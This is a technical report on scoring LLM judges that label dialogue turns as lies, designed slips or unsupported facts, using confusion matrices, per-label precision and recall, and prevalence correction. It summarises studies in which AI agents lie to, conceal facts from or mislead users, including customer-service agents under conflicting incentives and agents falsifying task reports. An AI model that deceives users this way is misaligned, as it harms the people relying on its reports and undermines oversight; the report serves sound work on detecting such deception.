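# Evaluating deception judges when some labels are rare: confusion matrices, per-label scores and paired tests

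## Deception labels, judges and the worked example

A deception judge is a person or model, now usually a large language model, that reads a dialogue and marks deception by giving each turn (one speaker's contribution) a label such as truthful or lie. Researchers use these judges to check what a language model says when it plays a suspect in a detective game, to audit the reports AI agents give their users, and to clean training data for lie detectors. To evaluate a judge, an evaluator compares its label on each turn with a reference label, which the evaluator takes as correct.

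The obvious score is the share of turns on which the judge's label matches the reference label, but it can hide errors on rare labels. If 20 turns in 1,000 carry a certain label, a judge can get all 20 wrong and still agree with the reference labels on 98% of the turns. Per-label scores make these errors easier to see, but interpreting them depends on how the labels are defined, and people who study deception do not all categorize it the same way.

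### What carries the label and who assigns it

A label can apply to one statement, a turn or a whole conversation. "I left at nine and I never met her" is one turn with two claims, and one may be true while the other is false, so anyone who labels turns needs a rule for combining claims. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides 163,016 transcripts for training detectors that read a model's internal activations. Under its strict rule, a response contains a knowing falsehood if the model believes at least one of the statements it asserts is false. A long turn therefore has more chances to get the label than a short one.

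*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications, over 16 turns on average. It gives one verdict, deceptive or not deceptive, for the whole run, but ties each positive verdict to a specific misleading event and to the turn in which the agent reported it. Without that link, a verdict on a whole run does not show whether the judge found the right turn.

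Reference labels come from a script, from the record of a game or from annotators. A script settles the label in advance. Cundy and Gleave (2025) took this approach in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Each of the 65,000 examples in their DolusChat dataset gives an assistant several facts to work from and pairs a truthful reply with a deceptive one. They call a reply deceptive only if it directly contradicts the earlier context. This definition removes nearly all doubt about the label, but it excludes lies about anything the context does not cover.

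The record of a game can also supply labels after the game ends. In Werewolf, where some players secretly kill others and then deny it, the log shows each player's role, so a werewolf's claim to know nothing about a death can be labeled false. When neither a script nor a record settles the label, annotators read the turn and decide. The annotator may be a model. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, check samples of their labels with Claude Fable 5, which follows a long written rubric. Such a model is also a judge, and its labels can be wrong, as can labels from a script.

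### Lies, designed slips, unsupported facts and their neighbours

Which label applies depends on whether the claim is false or unsupported by the script or record, whether the speaker knows that, and whether the scenario's writer planned it.

| Kind of turn | False or unsupported? | Does the speaker know? | Did the author plan it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | False | Yes | Yes, as a specific lie or as a licence to lie |
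| Designed slip | Contradicts an earlier claim or the evidence, but may itself be true | Usually unaware that it gives them away | Yes |
| Unsupported fact | Unsupported, and sometimes false | Often impossible to tell | No |
| Honest error | False | No | Sometimes |
| Evasion | Makes no claim that answers the question | Knows the answer | Sometimes |
| Omission | What the speaker does say is true | Knows the missing fact | Sometimes |

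A lie is a statement made to mislead that the speaker is meant to know is false. The definition says "meant to know" because the speaker is often a character played by a language model, and the script fixes what the character knows, not what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying by the model's own belief, as making a false statement while believing it to be false, and adds that everyday usage typically also requires an intention to deceive. The paper warns that a prompt asking for role-play may lead the model to adopt the false belief sincerely, in which case its output is not a lie under that definition. A reference label from a script can therefore be right about the character without showing anything about the model.

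A designed slip is a revealing error or contradiction that the scenario's author planned for a deceptive character. A suspect who denies ever meeting the victim and later mentions the colour of her kitchen has made a slip, even if he has the colour right. This is a working definition. No published study appears to use "designed slip" as a label, and no standard scheme uses this exact set of names.

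The closest published work to a set of designed slips is *TurnaboutLLM* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2025), which uses 306 puzzles from the detective video game series *Ace Attorney* and *Danganronpa*. In each puzzle, the player has to find the piece of evidence that contradicts a witness's testimony. The games' writers planned these contradictions, and the researchers marked the exact words that clash in the testimony and the evidence. (*TurnaboutLLM* calls each puzzle a "turn", but this report uses the word differently.) The puzzles are not a set of designed slips, because the witness who contradicts the evidence need not be lying and every puzzle contains a contradiction, whereas ordinary dialogue has long stretches without one.

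An unsupported fact is a specific claim that nothing in the script or record supports and that the author did not plan as a lie. It often arises when a language model fills a gap. An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes. In an evasion, the speaker dodges a question they know the answer to. In an omission, the speaker says only true things but leaves out something the listener needs.

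Whether the speaker knows is usually the hardest of the three questions to answer from the text alone. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack accurate information. It may have mixed evidence and agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may pursue a goal that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The sentence is the same in each case, so a judge who calls it a lie is making a claim about the process that produced it, and needs evidence beyond the sentence itself.

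### Why scripted interrogations yield known labels and unplanned inventions

An interrogation is a convenient source of labelled deception when the author and the suspect know the truth but the questioner does not. *Can Deception Detection Go Deeper?* (2024) describes simulated police interviews of this kind, which average about 35 turns. The suspect has a complete account of his actions and the officer has an incomplete one, so the suspect may try to hide whatever the officer's account leaves out.

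*Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (Rahmati and Zhao, 2026) presents *The Interrogation of Adrian Gale*, a detective game built as a research testbed. The player types questions to a suspect in a missing-person case, and a language model improvises the answers. The story is stored as a tree of authored statements. Each statement has a field that marks it as true or false within the story, and another that lists the statements it contradicts. In effect, the tree is a table of reference labels written before anyone plays.

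In one logged session, the suspect says he was at home that evening, mending the plumbing. When the detective presses him about the time, he says he misspoke and was working a night shift in the tunnels. The player links the two claims on a board, and the game confirms that the author had listed them as contradictory. The turn about the night shift is therefore a designed slip.

The same game also produced a lot of output that nobody had planned. Rahmati and Zhao had 33 people play two versions for 20 minutes each. In one version the tree controlled what the suspect could reveal, and in the other a single model was given a long prompt. They then searched the logs for what they call critical hallucinations, mostly claims that no author wrote and that break the story or lead the player to look for clues that do not exist. These appeared in 17.80% of responses without the tree and in 6.27% with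 it. The versions also differed in story details and interface, and the researchers note that they cannot isolate the effect of any one component. The second figure matters more for labelling, because even under tight control about one response in sixteen contained an error that no script could have labelled beforehand.

They sort these errors into five types: false alibis that no author wrote, contradictions of the physical setting, invented people or places, giving in to a player's bluff, and dropping out of character. Without the tree, false alibis accounted for 57.9% of the 152 errors. With it, invented people or places were the most common type, at 55.1% of 49 errors. The researchers count harmless additions, such as a hobby or a childhood memory, as successful role-play rather than errors.

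*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) leaves far more to the model. A player asks two AI agents up to four questions each about an incident, then has to shut off the deceptive one. The truthful agent's instructions forbid it to lie. The deceptive agent's instructions permit lying but do not require it, and in one scenario they tell the agent to change the subject at a certain question "without directly lying". An answer from the deceptive agent may therefore be a lie, an evasion, an invention or the truth.

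The game's record nevertheless holds only one label per agent. For their analysis of language, Candussio and colleagues labelled each of 2,269 answers with the role of the agent that gave it. These labels reliably show whether an answer came from the deceptive agent, but they are a poor guide to whether it is a lie. The deceptive agent hedged in 29.8% of its answers, against 16.6% for the truthful one, and it put questions back to the player three times as often. A simple classifier that used such markers identified the deceptive agent in 75.6% of sessions, compared with 56.6% for the human players. Training or scoring a turn-level judge on these labels could therefore reward it for recognising a manner of speaking rather than lies.

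A sample answer in the paper shows how an agent can invent details. Asked what it was doing at the time of the incident, the agent replies that it was busy monitoring daily activities and responding to users. The answer also mentions a university, which suggests the scenario about stolen bank credentials, but neither role in that scenario includes this account. The truthful chatbot had shut down for about an hour, and the deceptive one was committing the breach. The answer is false whichever agent gave it, but it is a lie only if the deceptive one did.

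### Three hard turns

Suppose a suspect believes his accomplice has left town but, to waste police time, tells the detective that his accomplice is still there. She has in fact missed her train, so his statement is true. Hollinsworth and colleagues would call it a knowing falsehood because their test concerns only belief, and they state explicitly that a knowing falsehood can be objectively true. Cooney and colleagues would not call it a lie, since they require the statement to be false. The working definition also requires falsity, because nobody can know that a true statement is false, so the turn counts as truthful. An evaluator who cares mainly about intent should use Hollinsworth and colleagues' rule instead, provided they choose it before labelling.

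Invented details that support a planned lie cause more trouble because they are common. Suppose the script has the suspect claim that he spent the evening mending pipes, and the model adds that he borrowed the wrench from a neighbour called Tom, who isn't in the script. If the suspect repeats the story about the pipes in the same turn, the turn contains the planned lie and takes that label. If the detective later asks who lent him the wrench and he answers only "Tom, from next door", the turn contains only the invented detail and is labelled an unsupported fact.

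The two turns get separate labels because they have different causes and effects. The author can plant evidence against a planned lie but not against the claim about Tom, so a player who follows up that claim finds nothing. One can fairly object that the claim would ordinarily be a lie, since the character was not mending pipes and so knows that Tom lent him nothing for the job. When there is no author, as when an evaluator audits an agent's report to a real user, the reason for separate labels no longer applies and "lie" is the better label.

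The answer also depends on how the author planned the deception. In the version of the Adrian Gale game without the tree, the suspect claimed to have been running errands and to have stopped at a 24-hour depot on the edge of town. That alibi is an unsupported fact when judged against a list of authored lies, but it is a lie with an invented detail under a general licence to lie, like the one in RogueAI. Rahmati and Zhao use the depot as an example of an invented place and, with the full answer, as an example of a false alibi, and both descriptions fit.

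The last hard case is an unplanned contradiction. For example, a model playing a guilty man says he locked the shop at ten, then six turns later says eleven. This looks like a designed slip, but it isn't in the author's plan, so that label does not apply. The turn is instead labeled by what it asserts. It is a lie if it restates a planned falsehood, an unsupported fact if the new hour has no basis in the script, and truthful if the character has let the truth slip out. Rahmati and Zhao similarly class abrupt true revelations as faulty pacing and leave them out of their error count. Without the author's notes, a judge has to guess whether a contradiction was planned from how neatly it exposes the crime.

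### How published schemes draw the lines

Zhang and colleagues sort misleading reports into falsification (an explicit claim that the execution record contradicts), equivocation (evasive or minimising language about a known problem) and concealment (leaving out a known and material fact). The auditor tries the mechanisms in that order and assigns exactly one primary mechanism to each misleading event. If an agent reports that it imported all ten files when the record supports only eight, the auditor records one falsification and does not add a concealment for the two missing files. A run can still have more than one mechanism if it contains separate events. The auditor returns "uncertain" when the evidence is not enough to tell the mechanisms apart. The researchers present the one-mechanism rule as their own adaptation of LH-Deception, an earlier scheme that allows several labels on one interaction.

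Allowing several labels per item preserves information that a single label discards, but the counts may no longer add up to the total, and the evaluator has to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no task. The single-label rule also makes the rare labels rarer. Because falsification is tested first, an event that fits both falsification and another label counts only as falsification, which is already the most common class. Across the nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the 414 deceptive runs with an agreed mechanism consist of 343 falsifications, 69 concealments and 2 equivocations. The order of the tests is unlikely to be the only reason for this imbalance, since agents may rarely equivocate and the language model that served as auditor may rarely detect it when they do. Two cases are far too few to show whether a judge can recognise equivocation.

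The same paper distinguishes failure from deception. An agent has not deceived anyone if it fails and admits it, or if it trusts a corrupted result it had no reason to doubt. For concealment and equivocation, the auditor must also cite evidence that the agent knew the fact before it first misled the user. This lets the auditor check what the agent knew against a log.

The rubric in *Telling FIBS* has four verdicts: truthful, untruthful, unverifiable and ambiguous. The last two are easy to confuse. "Unverifiable" means that the deciding fact is missing, for instance because a source document does not appear in the conversation and general knowledge cannot replace it. "Ambiguous" covers claims that are checkable in principle but that the annotator still cannot decide, and replies that make no checkable claim, such as "let us all stay calm". More evidence could settle an unverifiable item. If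 an item is ambiguous because the annotator cannot decide, it may need a clearer rule, while a reply with no checkable claim may need no verdict at all.

"Unsupported fact" does not match any one of those verdicts. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a plausible elaboration as truthful if nothing contradicts it. They count a claim to have seen something as a fabrication, and so untruthful, if the conversation gives the speaker no chance to see it. A later version of the rubric extends this to games with a log of movements. A player who claims to have been somewhere the log does not show them is untruthful, however ordinary the claim sounds. An invented alibi might therefore be labelled truthful, untruthful or unverifiable, depending on the details. An evaluator who uses reference labels from one scheme to score a judge trained on another will count some of these differences in definition as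 the judge's errors.

The schemes also differ in how they treat omission. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for deceptive output and found that all of them test fabrication, but only 18% test omission. They say this is because a benchmark for omission has to specify what the speaker should have said.

| Scheme | Labels | A plausible invented detail | A misleading omission |
|---|---|---|---|
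| Zhang and colleagues | Falsification, equivocation, concealment | Falsification, if the execution record contradicts it | Concealment, if the agent knew the fact and the report called for it |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Truthful, untruthful, unverifiable, ambiguous | Truthful, unless something rules it out | Truthful, if every assertion is true |
| Rahmati and Zhao | Five types of error | An error if it affects the investigation | No error; the suspect has to withhold facts |
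| Shi and colleagues | Fabrication, omission, pragmatic distortion (true but misleading framing) | Fabrication, if false | Omission |

### The constructed example

The calculations in the following sections use one constructed example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. It has 100 scripted interrogations of 10 turns each, or 1,000 turns in total. Each turn has exactly one reference label.

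| Reference label | Support (turns) | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 800 | 80% |
| Lie | 140 | 14% |
| Designed slip | 20 | 2% |
| Unsupported fact | 40 | 4% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% |

Support is the number of turns with a given reference label, and prevalence is the share of all turns with that label. The 100 conversations contain 20 designed slips, so at least 80 conversations contain none.

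The constructed scripts list their lies and slips, and only those listed count as planned. When a turn fits more than one label, "designed slip" takes precedence over "lie", and "lie" over "unsupported fact". The 40 unsupported facts therefore include only inventions outside a planned lie or slip, and the dialogues may well contain more. Everything else is labelled "truthful", including evasions and omissions that assert nothing false. The scripts contain no honest errors because none of the four labels fits them well.

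Two judges label all 1,000 turns. Neither sees the reference labels, and each has to choose one of the four labels for every turn.

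## What a confusion matrix shows

A confusion matrix counts the turns that received each combination of reference label and judge label. Each row covers the turns with one reference label, and each column covers the turns the judge gave one label. Correct answers lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Every other cell counts one kind of mistake, such as designed slips that the judge called lies.

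Judge A produces this matrix on the constructed example:

| Reference label | A: truthful | A: lie | A: slip | A: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 770 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 800 |
| Lie | 14 | 119 | 1 | 6 | 140 |
| Designed slip | 4 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 20 |
| Unsupported fact | 10 | 14 | 0 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 798 | 162 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 |

Judge B labels the same 1,000 turns as follows:

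| Reference label | B: truthful | B: lie | B: slip | B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 745 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 800 |
| Lie | 12 | 112 | 6 | 10 | 140 |
| Designed slip | 2 | 4 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| Unsupported fact | 6 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 765 | 152 | 30 | 53 | 1,000 |

The diagonal cells add up to 912 for A and 899 for B, so A agrees with the reference labels on 91.2% of turns and B on 89.9%. An evaluator with only those two figures would choose A. The matrices also show that A gets 25 more truthful turns and 7 more lies right than B, while B gets 7 more slips and 12 more unsupported facts right. The section "Testing two judges on the same turns" covers whether a gap of 13 turns could be chance.

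A confusion matrix may need one more column, because a language model acting as judge sometimes returns an answer that the scoring program cannot read. If the program counts that answer as "no lie" instead of putting it in a separate column, a formatting fault can look like a missed lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a study in which 18 models act as customer-service agents for companies that would gain by denying customers something they are owed, and GPT-5.1 judges whether each agent lied. When the researchers tried Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead, a small fraction of its answers were malformed, and their program scored those as "no lie". Claude Haiku 4.5's lie rates differed from GPT-5.1's by 6.8 percentage points on average, but by only 5.4 points when the researchers left out the malformed answers.

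### Counts, row shares and column shares

A labels 9 of the designed-slip turns as lies. The count in that cell is a very different percentage of its row total than of its column total.

| Reading | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 9 | 9 turns | How much does this mistake add to A's errors? |
| Row share | 9/20 | 45% | When a turn is a designed slip, how often does A call it a lie? |
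| Column share | 9/162 | 5.6% | When A calls a turn a lie, how often is it a designed slip? |

Row shares show how a judge treats a given kind of turn, and column shares show how far a user can trust a given label. A calls nearly half of the slips lies, which is a serious fault for a game designer who wants to know whether the planned slips came through. The same mistake hardly matters to someone collecting the turns that A calls lies, because slips make up less than 6% of those turns. By count, A's most frequent mistake is calling truthful turns lies, which it does 20 times, but that is only 2.5% of the truthful row.

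Row shares are the natural way to compare the two judges because both have the same row totals. The table gives A's share first and B's second, in percent.

| Reference label | Truthful | Lie | Slip | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 96.3 / 93.1 | 2.5 / 3.8 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 1.0 / 1.9 |
| Lie | 10.0 / 8.6 | 85.0 / 80.0 | 0.7 / 4.3 | 4.3 / 7.1 |
| Designed slip | 20.0 / 10.0 | 45.0 / 20.0 | 35.0 / 70.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
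| Unsupported fact | 25.0 / 15.0 | 35.0 / 15.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 40.0 / 70.0 |

On the diagonal, a row share is the label's recall and a column share is its precision (see "Precision, recall and F1 for each label"). The two can differ widely. In *PRISON* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2025), language models played characters in 60 crime scenarios rewritten from films. GPT-4o, which could see the whole scenario and the character's private thoughts, marked each sentence for five traits, such as false statements and psychological manipulation. Other models played detective and marked the same sentences from partial information. When the characters had explicit criminal instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet as detective found 77 of the 119 sentences that GPT-4o had marked as psychological manipulation, a row share of 65%. But it applied the label to 269 sentences in total, so the column share was 29%.

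Papers use the same name for different shares, so a reader has to check the denominator. The customer-service study reports a false-positive rate of 9.3% for GPT-5.1 and defines it as the share of the judge's lie labels that human annotators rejected, which is a column share. In most of statistics, the false-positive rate is a row share, meaning the share of items without the label that the judge labels anyway. For A's lie label, the column version is 43/162, or 26.5%, and the row version is 43/860, or 5.0%.

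### Lopsided pairs and scattered errors

A judge can confuse two labels in either direction, so each cell off the diagonal has a counterpart for the reverse error. A labels 9 slips as lies but only 1 lie as a slip. It labels 14 unsupported facts as lies and 6 lies as unsupported facts. In total, A's lie column contains 23 turns with a rare label, while its rare-label columns contain only 7 lies. This looks like a systematic error, in which A defaults to "lie" for anything suspicious.

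The imbalance between A's two kinds of error, calling slips lies and calling lies slips, matters even more because the example has seven times as many lies as slips. If A confused the two labels with the same chance of error on every turn, it would label about seven lies as slips for each slip it labelled as a lie. Instead, it labelled more slips as lies than lies as slips.

Within a pair, it is better to compare counts, which show whether one label gains turns at the other's expense. Row shares would make almost any pair with a rare label look lopsided. A calls 8 truthful turns unsupported and 10 unsupported facts truthful, which is nearly balanced, but these are 1% and 25% of their rows. That difference matters to anyone looking for unsupported facts, but it does not show a drift from one label to the other. B's confusion of slips and lies is also roughly balanced, with 4 turns one way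 and 6 the other. Borderline turns and occasional misreadings would produce counts like these, as well as the single lie that A calls a slip. With so few turns, the counts could also hide a mild drift.

A lopsided pair locates the error but does not explain it, so the evaluator should read the nine turns. A may have missed the contradiction and responded only to a shifty answer. Or the turns may contain a planned lie as well as a slip, in which case A correctly detected the lie but did not apply the rule that "designed slip" takes precedence. A clearer instruction might fix the second problem but would do little for the first. The 14 unsupported facts raise a similar question, since a judge without the script cannot easily determine whether the author planned the neighbour who lent the wrench.

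*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) tested judges on seven datasets of German and English texts with only two labels, truthful and deceptive. In three of the datasets, volunteers argued for a given statement, and a text counts as deceptive if its writer did not believe that statement. Four models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-14B and GPT-4o-mini, judged the texts with a simple prompt. All four heavily favoured the "truthful" label. They recognised most truthful texts but missed most deceptive ones, and they were usually right when they called a text deceptive.

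The researchers then asked three of these models to reason step by step before answering. This moved the errors to the opposite cell, as the models now called too many truthful texts deceptive, Mistral-7B most of all. Two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, again leaned towards "truthful" under every type of prompt. On the three belief-based datasets, none of these changes raised performance much above chance. One score was higher, but only because the model called every text deceptive under that prompt and most texts in the dataset were deceptive. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the direction of a current judge's bias has to be measured separately, but the results show that an imbalance between the two kinds of error can depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

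Part of this bias may also come from how the labels are defined. In one text, a volunteer explains that camels' humps contain fat, not water. The claim is correct, but the reference label is "deceptive" because the writer believed otherwise. Mistral-7B labelled the text truthful, citing its accuracy. The model had been prompted to put intention above accuracy, so its answer is an error by the study's standard. The answer would be correct under the working definition of a lie used here, which requires a false statement.

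Two annotators checked 6,000 of GPT-4o's labels in a study by Wu and colleagues, and both accepted 5,494 (91.6%). The researchers then read 100 cases that both annotators had rejected and found that GPT-4o often applied "psychological manipulation" to plain orders, an error that would appear throughout that label's column in a confusion matrix. In one example, the speaker tells someone to step out from behind some drapes when the phone rings and carry out the plan. This doesn't meet the definition, which requires the speaker to exploit an emotional weakness. GPT-4o also tended to miss subtle blame-shifting and statements that contradicted known facts.

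The overly broad use of "psychological manipulation" matters because it is also the study's most common trait label, at about 40% of the total. Wu and colleagues do not report how many of the 100 errors were of this type, but the annotators' votes give a rough bound. Both annotators rejected 4.3% of the labels they checked. If all of these were false "psychological manipulation" labels and the sample were typical, the label's share would fall to about 36%, still far above emotional disguise at a little over 20%. Psychological manipulation therefore still seems to be the most common trait, although the annotators could see the labels before voting and may have accepted too many. Their votes also cannot fill in a confusion matrix, because they did not record the correct label when they rejected one.

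Sometimes it is better to stop using a label. The judge in the customer-service study fills in twelve fields for each conversation, and one marks explicit pressure or urgency, such as a warning that an offer is about to expire. In early checks, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on this field in about a third of cases. It also overlapped heavily with the field for agents who persist after the customer objects. The researchers kept the pressure field for inspection but excluded it from their verdict on whether the agent had used a pushy tactic. This keeps errors in the field from affecting the verdict, but it means the study can't report a separate finding about pressure.

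Similar counts in a pair of opposite off-diagonal cells can hide two systematic errors that cancel out. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, had GPT-4.1 Mini score responses from Llama-3.1-70B for fabrication and for omission, each from 0 to 100, and compared its scores with a human rater's on 120 responses. Counting 50 or more as a positive, the two agreed on omission 82% of the time and disagreed on about 22 responses. In 9 of these, the judge scored omission low and the human scored it high. Most of the 9 also contained a lot of fabrication, and the judge had treated the two types as mutually exclusive, although the scoring allowed both to be high. In the other 13 or so, the judge scored omission high because a response left out some fact, even when the user did not need that fact to get an accurate answer. The judge was applying two separate rules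 with some consistency, but this became clear only from reading the responses, because a split of 9 to 13 looks like noise.

### What collapsing the labels hides

An evaluator can collapse a matrix by merging labels, most often into truthful and everything else. A's sixteen cells then become four:

| Reference label | A: truthful | A: not truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 770 | 30 | 800 |
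| Not truthful | 28 | 172 | 200 |
| Total | 798 | 202 | 1,000 |

A now finds 172 of the 200 turns that are not truthful, a recall of 86.0%, and 172 of its 202 warnings are correct, a precision of 85.1%. Its agreement with the reference labels rises from 91.2% to 94.2% of turns, though none of its answers changed. The gain comes from 30 turns where A correctly flagged a problem but chose the wrong label. Of those, 23 are the slips and unsupported facts that it labelled as lies, so merging the labels hides A's clearest systematic error.

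Collapsing the table hides the most about the rare labels. Judge A flags 16 of the 20 designed slips as not truthful but identifies only 7 of them as slips. Replacing every "slip" and "unsupported" in A's output with "lie" would leave the collapsed table unchanged, even though A would then identify no slips.

Collapsing the matrix also changes the comparison with B. B gives 235 warnings and finds 180 of the 200 turns that are not truthful, so its recall is 90.0% and its precision is 76.6%. B now seems to offer a few more catches but many more false alarms. In the full matrix, the larger difference is that B finds twice as many slips.

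Luikham's data show the same effect. The judge underrated omission in 9 of the 120 responses, but in only one did it find neither type of deception when the human had found some. These errors barely affect the count of deceptive responses, but they make the count of responses that deceive by omission too low. Most of the disagreement over exact scores was likewise among responses that both raters had scored at 50 or above. Luikham argues that this matters little because most of the analyses use only the two-way split. That is reasonable for those analyses, but the study also reports average scores out of 100, and the finer disagreement does matter for these.

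Merging labels makes sense when the decision has only two outcomes, for example when a team discards every training dialogue that contains anything untrue. Collecting the detailed labels first and merging them afterwards is safest, because nobody can recover the original sixteen cells from the four merged ones.

### From errors to wrong rates, and back

Many studies use a judge to measure how often something happens, such as how often a model lies, and report the judge's column totals as if they were the true rates. In the constructed example, the true rates are known:

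| Label | Reference labels | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 80.0% | 79.8% | 76.5% |
| Lie | 14.0% | 16.2% | 15.2% |
| Designed slip | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Unsupported fact | 4.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% |

Judge A's rate for truthful turns is almost perfect, but only because it misses 30 truthful turns and wrongly labels 28 others as truthful, so the errors nearly cancel out. An accurate rate therefore doesn't prove that the labels are accurate. Finding more slips doesn't guarantee a better estimate of their rate, either. Judge B finds twice as many slips as A, but both judges' totals are off by 10 turns, with A reporting half the true rate and B reporting one and a half times the true rate.

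*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* shows the size of this effect in practice. Four other judges regraded the stored conversations of three models. The agents' behaviour was identical, but the reported lie rates moved by an average of 3.4 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on the judge, and by as much as 20.3 points. The main comparisons held under every judge, with agents lying more when instructed to than when they only had an incentive, but the absolute rates were much less reliable.

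If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, it is possible to work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Take B and the slip label. B gives this label to 70% of true slips (14 of 20) and to 1.63% of all other turns (16 of 980). If the true share of slips is *p*, the share that B reports is

reported share = 0.70 × *p* + 0.0163 × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (reported share − 0.0163) / (0.70 − 0.0163).

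B's reported rate is 3.0%, so the estimate is (0.030 − 0.0163) / (0.70 − 0.0163), which is 2.0%. The subtraction in the numerator removes the false alarms, and the division corrects for the slips that B misses. The estimate is exact here because the error rates come from the same turns. The method is useful when an evaluator measures the error rates on a calibration set of turns with reference labels and applies them to new turns that have none.

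*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for any judge with two labels and shows which way the uncorrected rate errs. The judge reports too much of a label when it is rare, because false alarms outnumber misses, and too little when it is common, because misses outnumber false alarms. In the paper's example, a judge wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, so it overstates accuracy when true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that. For slips, the two kinds of error cancel at a prevalence of about 5.2% for B and about 0.5% for A, which rarely raises a false alarm. The true prevalence of the 20 slips lies between these values, so B overcounts slips and A undercounts them.

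With more than two labels, the whole matrix of row shares takes the place of the two error rates. Each reported rate is a sum over the rows. For A's lies, the sum is

0.162 = 0.80 × 0.025 + 0.14 × 0.85 + 0.02 × 0.45 + 0.04 × 0.35.

The first number in each product is the true share of a label, and the second is the share of turns with that label that A calls lies. The four labels give four such equations with four unknown true shares, and solving them corrects all the rates. Lee and colleagues do this by multiplying the reported rates by the inverse of the confusion matrix.

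The full version matters because B mislabels 4.3% of lies as slips, but only 1.3% of truthful turns. Suppose B is run on new interrogations where suspects lie far more often, with 54% truthful turns, 40% lies, 2% slips and 4% unsupported facts. If its row shares stay the same, B will label 3.8% of turns as slips. The two-label formula adjusts this to 3.2%, because it is still based on the old mixture of truthful turns and lies. The four equations give the correct 2.0%.

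### When the error rates do not carry over

The correction assumes that, for turns with a given reference label, the judge assigns each label at the same rate in the calibration set and in the new data. Each row's shares must therefore stay the same, even if the reference labels become more or less common, as in the example with more lies. Column shares can't be used instead because they change with prevalence. Lee and colleagues show that a correction based on column shares becomes biased when the mixture of labels shifts, while one based on row shares does not.

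The assumption fails when the turns become easier or harder to judge. Luikham altered some of the responses by adding a direction associated with deception to the model's internal activations, or subtracting it. The judge and the human agreed well on unaltered responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (a measure of agreement that discounts matches expected by chance, where 1 is perfect). They agreed equally well on moderately altered ones. Under the strongest alteration, which made the text less coherent, kappa fell to 0.39. That figure comes from only 30 responses, but a drop this large means error rates measured on normal text would give a wrong correction for the degraded text. In interrogations, a new author who writes subtler slips or a new suspect model that rambles could have the same effect.

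Changing the prompt can also break the assumption. When Velutharambath and colleagues asked smaller models to reason step by step, the models' errors reversed direction, so correcting the new results with the old prompt's matrix would have moved the estimated rate further from the truth. An evaluator who changes the judge's model or instructions needs a new matrix, even if the dialogues are the same.

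If B labelled only 1.0% of new turns as slips, the formula would give an impossible true share of −0.9%. Either the new sample happened to contain unusually few false alarms, or B's false-alarm rate on this material is lower than the 1.63% in the calibration set. Checking some of the new turns by hand is better than setting the answer to zero, which hides the problem.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating a separate matrix for each group when error rates depend on something measurable, such as response length, then correcting each group and averaging the results. This would suit dialogue, where turns vary widely in length, but it would leave few examples of rare labels in each group. Dividing the 20 slips between long and short turns would leave about 10 for each matrix, so catching one more or one fewer would change the judge's recall by about 10 percentage points.

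The correction also magnifies errors in its inputs. For B and slips the divisor is 0.68, so an error of one percentage point in the reported share becomes about 1.5 points in the corrected one. For A the divisor is 0.35, and the same error becomes nearly 3 points. If a judge gives a label to turns where it is correct hardly more often than to turns where it is wrong, the divisor is close to zero and no correction can make its rates reliable. This applies to the judges that performed near chance on the belief-based texts.

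An evaluator who has human labels can also ignore the judge and count how often each label occurs among them. Lee and colleagues compare this with the corrected estimate, using the same number of human labels, and find that the judge helps only if it is accurate enough. None of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough, although the stronger ones came closer.

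## Precision, recall and F1 for each label

To score a judge on one label, an evaluator treats all the other labels as one category. For designed slips, each of the 1,000 turns in the constructed example falls into one of four groups.

| Group | Reference label | Judge's label | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | Slip | Slip | 7 | 14 |
| False negatives (FN), or misses | Slip | Another label | 13 | 6 |
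| False positives (FP), or false alarms | Another label | Slip | 3 | 16 |
| True negatives (TN) | Another label | Another label | 977 | 964 |

Three scores follow from these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision estimates the probability that a turn is a slip, given that the judge calls it one. Recall estimates the probability that the judge calls a turn a slip, given that it is one. *Experiments with Three Approaches to Recognizing Lexical Entailment* (2014) interprets both measures the same way for search engines, where they originated.

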